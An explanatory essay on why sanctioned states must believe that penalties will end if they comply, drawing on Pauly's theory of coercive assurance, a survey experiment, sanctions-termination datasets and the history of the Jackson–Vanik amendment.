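# Will the sanctions end? Credible assurance of relief after a target complies

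## Why a target must believe that the penalty will end

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, investment or travel that a state or group of states imposes on another state, or on particular firms and people. Governments use them to punish, to signal disapproval, to weaken opponents and to coerce a change of conduct. The state or coalition that imposes the sanctions is the sender, and the state or firm subject to them is the target. When sanctions are used to coerce, the sender makes a demand and threatens to begin or continue the penalty unless the target complies. The target then has to decide whether complying is worth it, and much depends on whether the penalty will really end.

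In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the warning "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't". A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling had seen the same thing at home, where a vague warning of their father's anger was starting to work on one child until another remarked that "Daddy's mad already".

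In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly defines coercive assurance as a promise, stated or implied, to withhold or end the punishment once the target has met the demand. Pauly thinks that scholars and officials have neglected it in favour of the threat. By different counts, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, and stronger states have got what they demanded in only 36 percent of attempts. Weakness does not obviously explain these low rates. Pauly discusses other possible explanations. The target may think the threat is a bluff, or the demand may be one that no government could accept, such as its own removal.

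A target may also fear that giving way now will leave it weaker later. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications along with the territory. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that people doubt a promise because its maker may later gain by breaking it. Coercive assurance is a more immediate commitment problem, in which the target asks whether the present penalty will stop at all.

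### Assurance, bribes and goodwill

An assurance offers the target only an end to harm that the sender itself inflicts or threatens, unlike a bribe, which gives the target something new, such as aid or investment. Commentators often count the lifting of sanctions among the "carrots", but Pauly objects that it simply ends a punishment. A government that describes relief as a reward for an adversary will also find relief harder to deliver.

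During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States threatened to invade Cuba unless the Soviet Union removed its missiles. It also secretly offered a bribe, the withdrawal of its own Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and gave an assurance by pledging not to invade. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of the same book, Pauly cites research in Russian archives which found that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept President Kennedy's terms without the missile trade. If that is right, the assurance was enough. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view among scholars, and because Khrushchev received both, the case cannot show whether the assurance would have worked without the bribe.

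An assurance of relief also differs from general goodwill. A state that tells a rival "I mean you no harm" makes no demand and attaches no condition. A sender of sanctions cannot honestly say this, because it does mean harm and needs the target to believe so. It has to convince the target both that the harm is real and that the target can avoid it by complying.

### Grades of relief

"Lifting sanctions" can mean several things in law, and some give the target more assurance than others. Under a waiver, an official does not apply a sanction for a set time. A suspension stops a sanction's effect, for a fixed term or indefinitely, but leaves it in law. Termination abolishes it. *Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret, 2021) reviews eleven cases in which the United Nations, the European Union or the United States eased sanctions, and places the available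 measures on a scale from gestures of goodwill to full termination. According to the paper, a fixed-term suspension works much like a snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions quickly without a new agreement among those who lifted them. The suspension lapses unless the sender renews it, so opponents of relief can bring the sanction back by blocking the renewal.

Under American law, a president acting alone can suspend much of the pressure from sanctions but can end little of it, because termination tends to require more than a waiver does. *Presidential waiver authority*, a section of the US Code, allows the president to waive certain sanctions case by case, for no more than 180 days. A 2010 act on Iran also allows the president to waive several of its measures on finding that a waiver serves the national interest. But according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to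 the sanctions, *Iran* (2026), most of the act ends only after the president certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has verifiably dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles.

The US Treasury can also issue a general licence, a published permission for a class of transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. It can withdraw the licence in the same way.

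If relief is easy to reverse, a target may offer only concessions that it can reverse too. The advocacy group NIAC made this argument while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. Its *Barriers to Lifting US Sanctions in a Final Deal with Iran* warned that temporary waivers, which the White House would have to keep renewing, would inspire little confidence, and that Iran would probably offer concessions as limited and reversible as the relief. NIAC wanted a deal and broader relief, but the reasoning also holds for a sceptic.

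The target may not benefit even if sanctions are fully lifted in law. Much of the force of American measures comes from secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries that do business with the target. Banks and companies that fear these penalties often overcomply, avoiding legal business because the rules are unclear or may change. In 2023, when Washington approved a transfer of Iranian oil money out of South Korea, a number of banks refused to take part "despite the assurances we had given", according to a State Department spokesperson quoted by the Congressional Research Service. So bankers, as well as the target's government, have to believe the sender's promise.

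### The sender chooses twice

In the usual model of a threat, the sender sees conduct it dislikes and decides whether to threaten. The target then concedes or defies. If the target defies, the sender decides whether to punish or back down. A concession ends the game in peace, and the only uncertainty is whether the sender would carry out its threat.

Pauly adds a second choice for the sender, who decides again whether to punish after the target concedes. The target anticipates this choice, so its initial decision depends partly on what it expects the sender to do. Pauly calls this a concession gamble. The target weighs the value of what it would give up, the credibility of the threat, the severity of the punishment, any reward on offer, and the probability that it will be punished even if it concedes.

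Pauly gives these variables in words. A small inequality with invented numbers can illustrate how they combine, leaving rewards aside. Let *v* be the value to the target of what it must give up, and *C* the cost of the penalty. Let *p* be the chance that the target suffers the penalty if it defies, and *q* the chance that it suffers the penalty if it complies. Defiance is then worth *v* − *pC*, because the target keeps what it has and risks the penalty. Compliance is worth −*qC*. The target does better by complying if

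(*p* − *q*)*C* > *v*.

The difference *p* − *q* is how much complying reduces the target's chance of being penalized. For sanctions already in force, *p* is the chance that they continue if the target defies them, and *q* is the chance that they continue or come back if it complies. The table uses *v* = 4 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *C* | (*p* − *q*)*C* | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
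| The target trusts the assurance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | Complies |
| The target doubts the assurance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | Defies |
| Same doubt, threat now certain | 1.0 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | Gains nothing by complying |
| Same doubt, harsher penalty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15 | 4.5 | Complies |
| Harsher penalty, deeper doubt | 0.9 | 0.7 | 15 | 3 | Defies |

In the second row, the sender's threat is very believable but still fails. Even a completely certain threat would fail, because the left side would rise only to 4, which equals what the target would lose by complying. A harsher penalty does work if nothing else changes. With a penalty of 10, the target will comply as long as *q* stays below 0.5, and with a penalty of 15, it will tolerate a *q* of up to about 0.63. This fits Pauly's observation that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal to escape a more severe punishment. But once *q* is as high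 as *p*, the left side is zero and no penalty is large enough.

The last row shows the assurance dilemma, Pauly's term for how steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable. To impose a harsher penalty, senders usually have to recruit allies, rally public opinion, or write the sanctions into legislation that combines the demands of several interest groups. Everyone they bring in may later have a say in whether the penalty ends. If this raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.7, it cancels the effect of raising the cost by half.

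A ransomware attack in May 2017 comes close to the case in the second row. Hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry program to encrypt files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. The harm was already done and the price was modest, but victims had no sign that paying would bring their files back. Pauly reports that about 300 had paid after a week. Some victims surely had backups or no easy way to pay, so the figure does not isolate the effect of assurance. It does show that a severe and credible threat can achieve little when victims see no sign that complying will end the harm.

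Two fears affect *q*. The sender may never lift the sanctions after the target complies, or it may lift them and reimpose them some years later. Pauly considers the first fear more important, since a target that expects no relief has little incentive to concede. A target that expects relief for a few years may still find the bargain worthwhile. Nobody can observe *q* directly, so Pauly rates it as low, medium or high, relying where possible on what the target's leaders said at the time.

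### Why the promise is not automatic

Many theories of coercion leave out the sender's second choice, whether to end the penalty after the target complies, because they assume the outcome is obvious. On this view, the target need not worry, because punishing also hurts the sender, which has no reason to continue once it has what it wanted.

A target threatened with war can often reasonably assume that it will be spared if it complies, because bombing costs money and lives and requires the government to act. Sanctions in force, as Pauly observes, are already "on" during the negotiation, whereas military force is often still "off". The sender must therefore act to keep its promise of relief. If the government loses interest, the legislature is deadlocked, or officials cannot agree on whether the target has done enough, the sanctions continue.

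The target still has some reason to expect relief, because sanctions cost the sender's own exporters and banks money, and those firms may press for the sanctions to be lifted. But the sender has tolerated these losses for as long as the sanctions have lasted, while lifting them carries a new political risk for the official who must sign the order and answer for it.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make the opponent do something. In deterrence, both sides can see every day that the promise holds, because the opponent stays back and nobody shoots. Compellence often requires the sender to punish the target until it acts, so the target must trust that the sender will then stop and make no further demands. Schelling thought this was hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

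Later writers use the term "reputation for restraint" for such a record of leaving targets alone once they have complied. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that powerful senders need this reputation most, because power makes their threats more credible but their assurances less so.

The problem is worse because a target's concessions are often harder to reverse than the sender's relief. A target that dismantles a factory or destroys a stock of weapons may need years to rebuild them, and it can never take back information that it has given to inspectors. The sender can withdraw relief within days. The Congressional Research Service records that the US Treasury authorised sales of Iranian oil by general licence on 22 June 2026 and revoked the licence on 7 July. In 2018 the United States had already restored the sanctions that it lifted under an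 earlier nuclear deal. A target that has to move first may therefore have nothing left to trade before the sender has lost anything.

Relief should be reversible for a good reason: targets cheat too. Hudáková and colleagues present reversibility as reassuring to senders, who can ease sanctions without losing leverage because they can reimpose them if the target returns to its old conduct. Schelling likewise noted that where compliance takes time, the sender needs some pledge or hostage, or else a threat that it can renew. But a sender that can reimpose sanctions after cheating can usually also reimpose them when the target has complied, so the target needs some limit on the grounds for reimposing them.

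Pauly warns that counting how often senders break their promises is a misleading way to measure the danger of betrayal. Targets that expect betrayal do not concede, so the least credible assurances are never tested, and the record contains mainly promises that targets found believable.

### Why punishment may follow compliance, and what a sender can do

The simplest reason a penalty may continue after a target complies is that the sender is acting in bad faith. The sender may want a pretext for war, or want to make an example of the target whatever the target does. During the 1975 crisis over the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, to show other would-be hostage-takers that the United States, not they, would set the risks.

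Pauly argues that sincere senders also end up punishing targets that comply. He gives three causes and a remedy for each. His evidence comes mainly from the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, where he compares the timing of concessions with changes in how the leaders saw threats and assurances. He also counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threatening sanctions or force, 15 of which produced some concession. He acknowledges that this rate does not prove his theory, and it includes concessions that later collapsed.

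Senders usually have more than one grievance. If the same sanctions punish a weapons programme and human rights abuses, a target that gives up the weapons still faces the sanctions. Pauly calls such demands entangled. Most of the 2010 act on Iran, for example, can stay in force because of missiles and support for terrorism even after the nuclear dispute is settled. Demands can also grow during the bargaining. Schelling observed that once a coercive campaign starts, the sender has an opportunity, and a temptation, to revise its aims halfway through.

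Japan may have stopped believing in 1941 that concessions would end the American oil embargo. When the Japanese ambassador offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt replied with two more conditions, and after further talks in November the United States presented ten additional demands. Pauly thinks Japan attacked partly because its government no longer saw any way to end the embargo. But he also reports that Tokyo kept its diplomats negotiating after it had decided on war, and he grants that no theory of coercion explains the Pacific War by itself.

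The remedy is to attach a separate penalty to each demand and lift that penalty when the target meets the demand. This takes political effort, because the groups behind the other demands will resist losing their leverage. Pauly sees the effort as an advantage, because a sender that was only pretending to bargain would be unlikely to make it.

When a penalty comes from several senders, or from one sender with several centres of power, a target that satisfies one of them may still be penalised by another. Pauly ranks the members of a coalition by how much they want from the target. Those who would settle for less than the main sender are partners, and will go along with its bargain. Those who want more are potential spoilers, who can keep or restore the penalty whatever the main sender has agreed. A spoiler can be a legislature, an ally or the next government.

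Pauly's example is from 1757, when a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and promised it safe retreat. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, did not regard the terms as legitimate and attacked the departing columns. The general may have been sincere, but his promise did not protect the British.

The main sender can deal with spoilers by winning them over, compensating them, or keeping them out of the negotiation. Keeping them out is the easiest option at the time but probably the least durable, since an excluded legislature or ally still has its powers after the signing. Pauly responds that preventing a bargain is easier than undoing one. That is plausible for an ally whose consent nobody needs, but much less so for a legislature that has to vote before a sanction can end.

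If a government makes a concession that reveals new wrongdoing, such as admitting to a secret programme, the sender may conclude that it asked for too little or that it is dealing with a liar, and increase the pressure. The sender cannot fully guarantee its restraint in this case because it does not know how it will react to what it learns. The target's safest course is therefore to admit only what the sender has already discovered.

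A sender can show the target what the sender already knows, so that a confession adds little. In August 1977 the United States suspected that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. South African officials denied it and asked for proof. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance offered to show them photographs and gave the coordinates of a drilling rig, a tower and an airstrip. President Carter wrote to his national security adviser that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, as long as there was no test. Within days South Africa pledged not to develop or test nuclear explosives. It cancelled the test but had no intention of keeping the wider pledge, and went on to build six bombs.

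## An experiment and the record of how sanctions end

Historical cases rarely reveal the effect of an assurance alone, because the sender's power, demand and past conduct also vary. A survey experiment can change one fact about a crisis at a time and hold the rest fixed. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues presented a hypothetical crisis to a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, after preregistering their design and hypotheses.

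### An imagined crisis in the East China Sea

In the story, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story explain that these measures would be provocations against American forces in the area, meant to press them to withdraw.

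The researchers then randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that the United States was militarily superior in the region, others that China was. All read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020 by dividing the Paracel Islands. Some then read that China had kept to that deal for five years, which gave it a reputation for restraint, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

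Respondents answered three questions in the role of a policy adviser. The first measured the credibility of the threat by how likely they thought China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand. The second measured the credibility of the assurance by how likely they thought China was to contest that presence later even if the United States gave up the islands. Both used a five-point scale. The third measured resolve on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. Its two middle options were to refuse but ask Japan to concede, either if any conflict arose or only after more than 100 American deaths.

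Cebul and colleagues predicted that greater Chinese power would make the threat more credible and the assurance less credible. They also predicted that a record of restraint would make the assurance more credible and weaken the resolve to resist. They made no prediction about the net effect of power on resolve. The table shows the change in average answers, in scale points, without statistical controls.

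| Outcome | China is militarily superior | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the threat | +0.397 | −0.005 |
| Credibility of the assurance | −0.181 | +0.340 |
| Resolve to resist | −0.184 | −0.287 |

All four hypotheses held. The standard errors lie between 0.064 and 0.076, so chance could easily explain only the tiny effect of China's record on the credibility of its threat. A sender can apparently become more trustworthy without looking weaker. The effects are modest. China's record moved trust in its assurance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation and accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in that trust. In a simulation with the other variables at their averages, it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

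The result for power counts against the view that American coercion fails because America is so strong. Greater power made the assurance less credible, but it raised the credibility of the threat about twice as much, and on balance respondents became more willing to give way. Cebul and colleagues note that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power had plenty of room to make the threat more credible. They suggest that if everyone already believes a sender's threats, more power may do little except deepen doubts about its restraint. That may be true of the United States, but the experiment did not test a threat that was close to certain from the start.

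Cebul and colleagues also estimated how much of each effect came from changes in beliefs about the threat and how much from changes in beliefs about the assurance. Power reduced resolve overall, but it also strengthened resolve by weakening trust in the assurance. These estimates are less secure than the figures in the table because the researchers randomised the facts in the story, not the beliefs. Someone generally suspicious of China may both doubt its promises and want to stand firm, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule this out.

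### From a survey to sanctions

The respondents were citizens, but leaders decide whether to concede. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that policy elites are more patient than the public, less inclined to gamble when facing losses, and better at thinking through an opponent's next move. Judging an assurance takes that kind of forward thinking, so they argue that a public sample makes the test harder. They expect leaders to respond in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same degree. When they repeated the analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers, they got similar results. This is a fair defence of the direction of the effects but doesn't help much with their size, since even a well-educated respondent doesn't have intelligence reports, rivals for office or an army to consult.

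The demand is also unusual. The islands are not American, so the resolve question partly measures how many American lives respondents think a Japanese claim is worth. Gaining territory may also put the challenger in a better position to make its next demand, unlike some concessions that senders of sanctions seek.

The survey's scenario also differs from sanctions already in force. China has not yet imposed a penalty, so it can keep its promise by doing nothing, whereas a government with existing sanctions has to lift them. The assurance question is about pressure "at a later date", which is closer to the fear of renewed sanctions than to the fear that the present ones will never end. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider a coercer's record, but it provides little evidence about whether they would trust a legislature to repeal a law.

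The experiment also compared a China that kept its bargain with a China that broke it, and had no version in which respondents knew nothing of its record. So good conduct may have earned very little trust, while bad conduct destroyed a lot. That difference matters to a sender deciding whether to invest in a reputation for restraint.

### Power and the next demand

The fear that one concession will invite another demand has a longer history in research on military threats. Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) models a weak state that resists a strong one to look tough and deter later demands. The strong state could still get its way by asking for less, or by compensating the weak state for the damage to its reputation. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate this damage and so offer too little.

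Sechser's example is from 1939, when Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a revised border from Finland. The Finns refused, fought for three months and lost more territory than he had asked for.

Cebul and colleagues have a simpler explanation for such refusals. In their account, the target expects the challenger to pressure it again even if it complies, so it may as well keep what it has for now. It isn't refusing in order to impress anyone.

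Either account implies that a coercer should do better if something limits its ability to make further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this on more than 200 coercive threats and found that coercers with less ability to start new challenges succeeded more often. Sechser also argues, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, that military power tempts coercers into larger and riskier demands. If so, constrained coercers may succeed partly because they ask for less, and not only because targets trust them to stop.

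A strong sender that cannot or will not limit its power can still build a reputation for restraint. Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. A sender that expects to coerce other states later has a reputation to lose if it exploits a target that complied. Its past conduct also gives targets some indication of how much it wants. They point to Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then bound Germany in a series of treaties, which for some decades reassured neighbours who might have allied against it.

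This kind of reputation is narrower than a reputation for honesty. A state that other governments have caught bluffing may still have kept every bargain it made. Reputations also fade, and some belong to a leader rather than a country. This is a serious limitation for sanctions, because relief often has to outlast the government that promised it. But a bad record does not always prevent a deal. Pauly notes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that Iran made a nuclear bargain with the United States even after the fall of Muammar Qaddafi, who had given up Libya's weapons programme under American pressure.

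### How real sanctions end

Julia Grauvogel and Hana Attia's *Easier In Than Out* (2019), a policy paper for the Hamburg research institute GIGA, counts 292 sanctions cases since 1990 in which the sender was the United States, the European Union, the United Nations or a regional organisation. By 2018 senders had lifted about 85 percent of these sanctions, but fewer than half of the cases had ended because the target made meaningful concessions.

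Other counts are no more encouraging. GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions* describes a larger version of the dataset, with almost 400 cases. Senders had lifted more than 74 percent of them, and less than a third had ended with complete compliance. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia 2020) cites a separate dataset in which around 30 percent of imposed sanctions fully or partly succeeded. The three counts cover different cases and define success differently, so they do not show a trend.

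By the first count, senders gave up in more than a third of all cases without getting meaningful concessions. A target can therefore hope to escape sanctions by waiting. In the previous section's inequality, *p* was the chance that sanctions continue if the target defies them, and it may be well below 1 over a long enough period. Even a fairly trustworthy promise of relief may not persuade a target to comply if it might get relief without conceding anything.

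Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, asked what leads sanctions to end by the target complying or by the sender capitulating. They used a competing risks model, a statistical method for events that can end in more than one way. Sanctions still in force may end either way at any moment, but one ending rules out the other. The model estimates separately how various conditions affect the likelihood of each.

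Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to capitulate when they were politically aligned with the target or when their leadership changed. The sender's next election therefore gives a target reason both to doubt a promise of relief and to hold out for a better offer.

In 2009, for example, the new Obama administration lifted sanctions on 44 countries. The Bush administration had imposed them because those countries would not formally grant Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. GIGA attributes 150 cases to the United States, and more than 35 of them date from 2003, when Washington was pursuing that dispute, so one unusual policy could weigh heavily in any average.

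Domestic politics can also keep sanctions going. Dorussen and Mo (2001), in *Ending Economic Sanctions*, modelled a government that deliberately involves domestic groups with a stake in the dispute. The government would then lose support at home if it backed down, so its demands carry more weight abroad. But the same groups will object to a compromise, which creates an assurance dilemma within the sender's own politics and makes the dispute harder to settle.

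Dorussen and Mo tested the idea on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that such commitments affect how long sanctions last. But Early and Cilizoglu (2020) report in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that the standard dataset for those years has only 116 cases. They also question how far findings from the twentieth century apply to newer sanctions, which more often target finance, individuals and firms.

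In *Ending Economic Coercion*, Morgan and Krustev (2011) argue that both bargaining and domestic politics are needed to explain when sanctions end. Bargaining alone is a poor explanation for episodes that last decades, because two sides that were only bargaining should settle fairly soon. Changes in a ruling coalition cannot explain episodes that end within a few months.

### Expiry dates and stated conditions

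A sender might make its promise of relief more believable by specifying how the sanctions will end when it first imposes them. With an expiry date, the sanctions lapse unless the sender renews them, so deadlock favours the target, whereas deadlock during a temporary suspension brings the sanctions back. A review clause is weaker because it only requires officials to look at the measures again. If the conditions for termination are clear, the target knows what it has to do, and others can more easily see that it has done it.

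The United States imposes the most sanctions, but GIGA found expiry dates in only 5 percent of American decisions and review provisions in around 10 percent. More than a third of the American documents set no clear objectives. By contrast, most UN cases had both review provisions and clearly stated requirements for relief.

The average length of sanctions cannot isolate the effect of expiry clauses. American sanctions also last longest, at eight years on average, but UN sanctions last nearly as long, at seven, despite their more careful design. EU sanctions average six years and those of regional organisations five, partly because both often respond to coups, and sanctions over coups tend to end quickly. Senders may also choose expiry dates for disputes they expect to settle soon. The case for expiry clauses rests mainly on how they change the default.

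A sender's clauses also cover only its own measures. More than 50 of the 109 countries in GIGA's data faced several senders at once, and the senders all lifted their sanctions in the same year in fewer than a third of these cases. The EU eased its measures on Zimbabwe while the United States kept its own. People there tended to confuse the two, so European relief did not look like a step towards the end of sanctions.

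### The sender's fear of being cheated

The sender also has reason for doubt. Lifting sanctions gives the target money and access to goods, which it may use for the conduct the sanctions were meant to stop. *Ending Economic Sanctions in the Shadow of Bargaining Problems* (Cilizoglu 2023) starts from this fear. The sender wants to resume profitable trade, but the target cannot commit to keeping its side of the bargain once it has relief, and the sender cannot observe the target's conduct perfectly.

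Cilizoglu built a model of this problem and tested it on data about past sanctions. Sanctions were more likely to end when the sender could detect whether the target was complying, but only if the target found the promised relief attractive. Targets that had found ways to offset the cost of sanctions had little reason to negotiate, no matter how good the monitoring was.

The sender's caution is reasonable on this account. It need not be vindictive or captive to a lobby to keep sanctions in place. Suppose that maintaining them costs the sender *k*, and that lifting them carries a chance *r* that the target will cheat and do damage *D*, which continued sanctions would have prevented. The sender gains by lifting only if

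*rD* < *k*.

If *k* is 2 and *D* is 10, the sender will lift as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 0.2.

These invented numbers can be combined with those of the previous section, where a target facing a penalty of 10 would comply as long as it put *q*, the chance of suffering the penalty anyway, below 0.5. Suppose the sender puts the chance of cheating at 0.1 and intends to lift the sanctions, while the target puts *q* at 0.45. The target agrees to comply but keeps some equipment in storage in case relief doesn't come. The sender finds signs of this, raises its estimate of cheating to 0.3, and delays relief. The target's *q* then rises above 0.5, so it now does better by defying. Both sides were willing to make the bargain at first, and each precaution was sensible on its own.

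Doubt about relief also affects Cilizoglu's second condition, because a target will not find relief very attractive if it expects sanctions to return in two years. Good inspections reduce the sender's fear and remove an excuse for delay, but they don't show what the sender's next government will do.

*Ending Economic Coercion and the Consequences of Sanctions Removal* (Cilizoglu 2018) found that sanctions return mainly because of politics in the sender country, and not always because of anything the target has done. Companies appear to understand this, since firms based in the sender country increased their investment after sanctions ended only if both governments credibly assured them that the sanctions would not return.

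### What targets believed

None of these datasets contains the target's own estimate of *q*. A government that defies sanctions may distrust the promise of relief, expect the sender to give up soon, or value its weapons more than its trade, and the data don't distinguish between these reasons. A target that complies may be confident of relief or just desperate enough to gamble on it.

The cases in the datasets are also a skewed sample. Early and Cilizoglu point out that the targets easiest to coerce give in when threatened and are never sanctioned. The older datasets include only cases in which sanctions were imposed, so they omit many of the cases in which a target may have believed both the threat and the assurance.

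Even the end of sanctions is hard to record. GIGA found that senders removed sanctions gradually in more than 43 percent of cases. Grauvogel and Attia add that UN measures against Libya had become dormant before the Security Council formally lifted them, and that the EU lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them on the same grounds. A dataset that gives each case a single end date cannot show how much relief the target had received by then, or how long the target expected that relief to last.

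A target's conduct sometimes gives a better clue to what it believes. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller on armed groups whose members the International Criminal Court had indicted. These groups' attacks on civilians fell substantially after the indictments, then returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. The groups behaved as if they had expected better conduct to bring relief, then stopped expecting it. But this is an inference from their behavior, and the fighting may have changed for other reasons. Direct evidence of belief has to come from what leaders said to one another before they decided, and governments seldom release records of those conversations. The recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers are an exception.

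## Sanctions written into law: the Soviet Union, South Africa and Syria

A president can usually withdraw a sanction that a president imposed, but ending one that Congress wrote into law takes another statute, unless the original law provides for its end. Three American laws differed in how they allowed for relief. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, let the president ease its penalties but not abolish them. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 listed the steps South Africa had to take for the Act's sanctions to end. The Caesar Act of 2019 allowed temporary relief for Syria, and Congress repealed it a year after the government it targeted fell.

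### Emigration and trade with the Soviet Union

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education. The fees could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying trade benefits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The benefits included government credits and "most favoured nation" status, which despite its name only gives a country the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges nearly every trading partner.

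The Soviet Union gave way on the emigration fees almost at once. Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, dates their end to late 1972, two years before the amendment passed. Jackson pressed on because he feared the Soviet Union would bring the fees back, and because he wanted free emigration, not only an end to the fees.

Korey, who supported the amendment and took part in the Jewish organisations' deliberations, recounts what followed in *Jackson-Vanik*. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated with Soviet officials and, at the same time, with Jackson and two other senators. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed letting 45,000 Jews leave each year, and the senators asked for 75,000. Jackson settled on 60,000 as the benchmark for compliance. In return he agreed that the president could waive the restrictions, at first for eighteen months and then for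 a year at a time. He announced the terms in October. Gromyko promptly wrote to Kissinger denying that Moscow had given any such assurance, and Kissinger kept the letter from the Senate.

By December Congress was close to passing a separate amendment that limited American credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. The Soviet government had wanted more than $1 billion over three years. It published Gromyko's letter the day before the Senate's final vote, and some weeks later it abandoned the 1972 trade agreement. Korey blames the credit limit, which changed the terms after the two sides had apparently agreed on them. But Gromyko had written his letter nearly two months earlier, so Soviet leaders probably objected to Jackson's public terms as well. In either case, Congress could change the value of Kissinger's bargain without his consent.

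The amendment gave the president two ways to grant benefits to a country. He could report every six months that it was not restricting emigration, or he could waive that requirement for a year after receiving assurances of progress. Neither step needed congressional approval, although Congress could block either one by passing a joint resolution. The country remained subject to the amendment in both cases.

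The table lists Soviet conduct alongside the relief Moscow received. The figures come from Korey and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Relief under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 28,000 | None |
| 1979 | 51,320 | None |
| 1980 | Fewer than 22,000 | None |
| 1984 | 896 | None |
| 1989 | 72,000 | None |
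| 1990 | 213,000 | First waiver, in December |

In 1979 emigration came fairly close to Jackson's benchmark, and the Carter administration discussed a waiver. When reporters asked whether the numbers were high enough, a State Department spokesman could not say yes or no, according to JTA's *U.S. Seen Moving Toward Giving the Soviet Union Trade Benefits*. The Union for Reform Judaism's *Waiver of Jackson-Vanik* says American Jewish groups hesitated to ask for a waiver because they suspected the rise in emigration was temporary. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter assured Jackson in an October 1980 letter, *Trade With the Soviet Union*, that he would not consider changing the amendment, citing both the Soviet troops and the denials of emigration.

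The invasion of Afghanistan and the general breakdown in relations explain the collapse in emigration after 1979 at least as well as the idea that the Soviet Union withdrew a concession that had earned it nothing. Korey also links the earlier rise in emigration to Soviet hopes that the Senate would ratify an arms control treaty, so trade may not have been the main aim. The waiver could work for a country in better standing. Hungary, for example, gave written assurances on emigration and got its trade agreement in 1978.

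The first Soviet waiver came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had opened the borders. In an announcement kept by The American Presidency Project, the White House cited an estimated 360,000 emigrants of all kinds in 1990 and offered up to $1 billion in credit guarantees for American food. The waiver ran until at least the following July. Russia received ordinary tariffs under another waiver in 1992, and in 1994 President Clinton found Russia in full compliance.

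From then on the relief was steady, though formally conditional. Pregelj counts 25 countries that had received waivers by 2005. Members of Congress often tried to block the renewals and always failed, and nobody tried to block a finding of compliance. For twenty years before repeal, Russia therefore had most of what the amendment withheld, but it could not get the reviews to end.

### Why repeal took until 2012

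President Boris Yeltsin asked Clinton to do away with the Jackson-Vanik amendment in April 1993. The next year, Vanik told the Russian prime minister that it was "firm as concrete" and that only Congress could release Russia from it. In November 2001, President George W. Bush promised to work with Congress on repeal, in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Council.

By then other disputes had become tied to repeal of the law. Russia restricted imports of American poultry in 2002, and the American Farm Bureau Federation refused to support repeal until Russia lifted the restrictions. Senator Charles Grassley, whose committee handled the matter, told The Washington Times (2003) that Russia had lost votes over both its barriers to American meat and its lack of support on Iraq. JTA's *Amendment on Soviet Emigration Won't Go Away* also lists disputes over intellectual property and Russia's ties to Iran's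 nuclear programme. In 2011 Republicans were holding up repeal until President Obama submitted trade agreements with Colombia and Panama (The Moscow Times, *New US Push to Lift Cold War Trade Rules*, 2011), a condition Russia could do nothing about.

Most of the Jewish organisations that had fought for the amendment now wanted Russia released from it. One, the Union of Councils for Jews in the Former Soviet Union, preferred to keep the regular review until something replaced it, because it worried about rising xenophobia in Russia. Several experts interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* thought the stated objections were largely excuses and that Congress kept the law to assert itself against the president.

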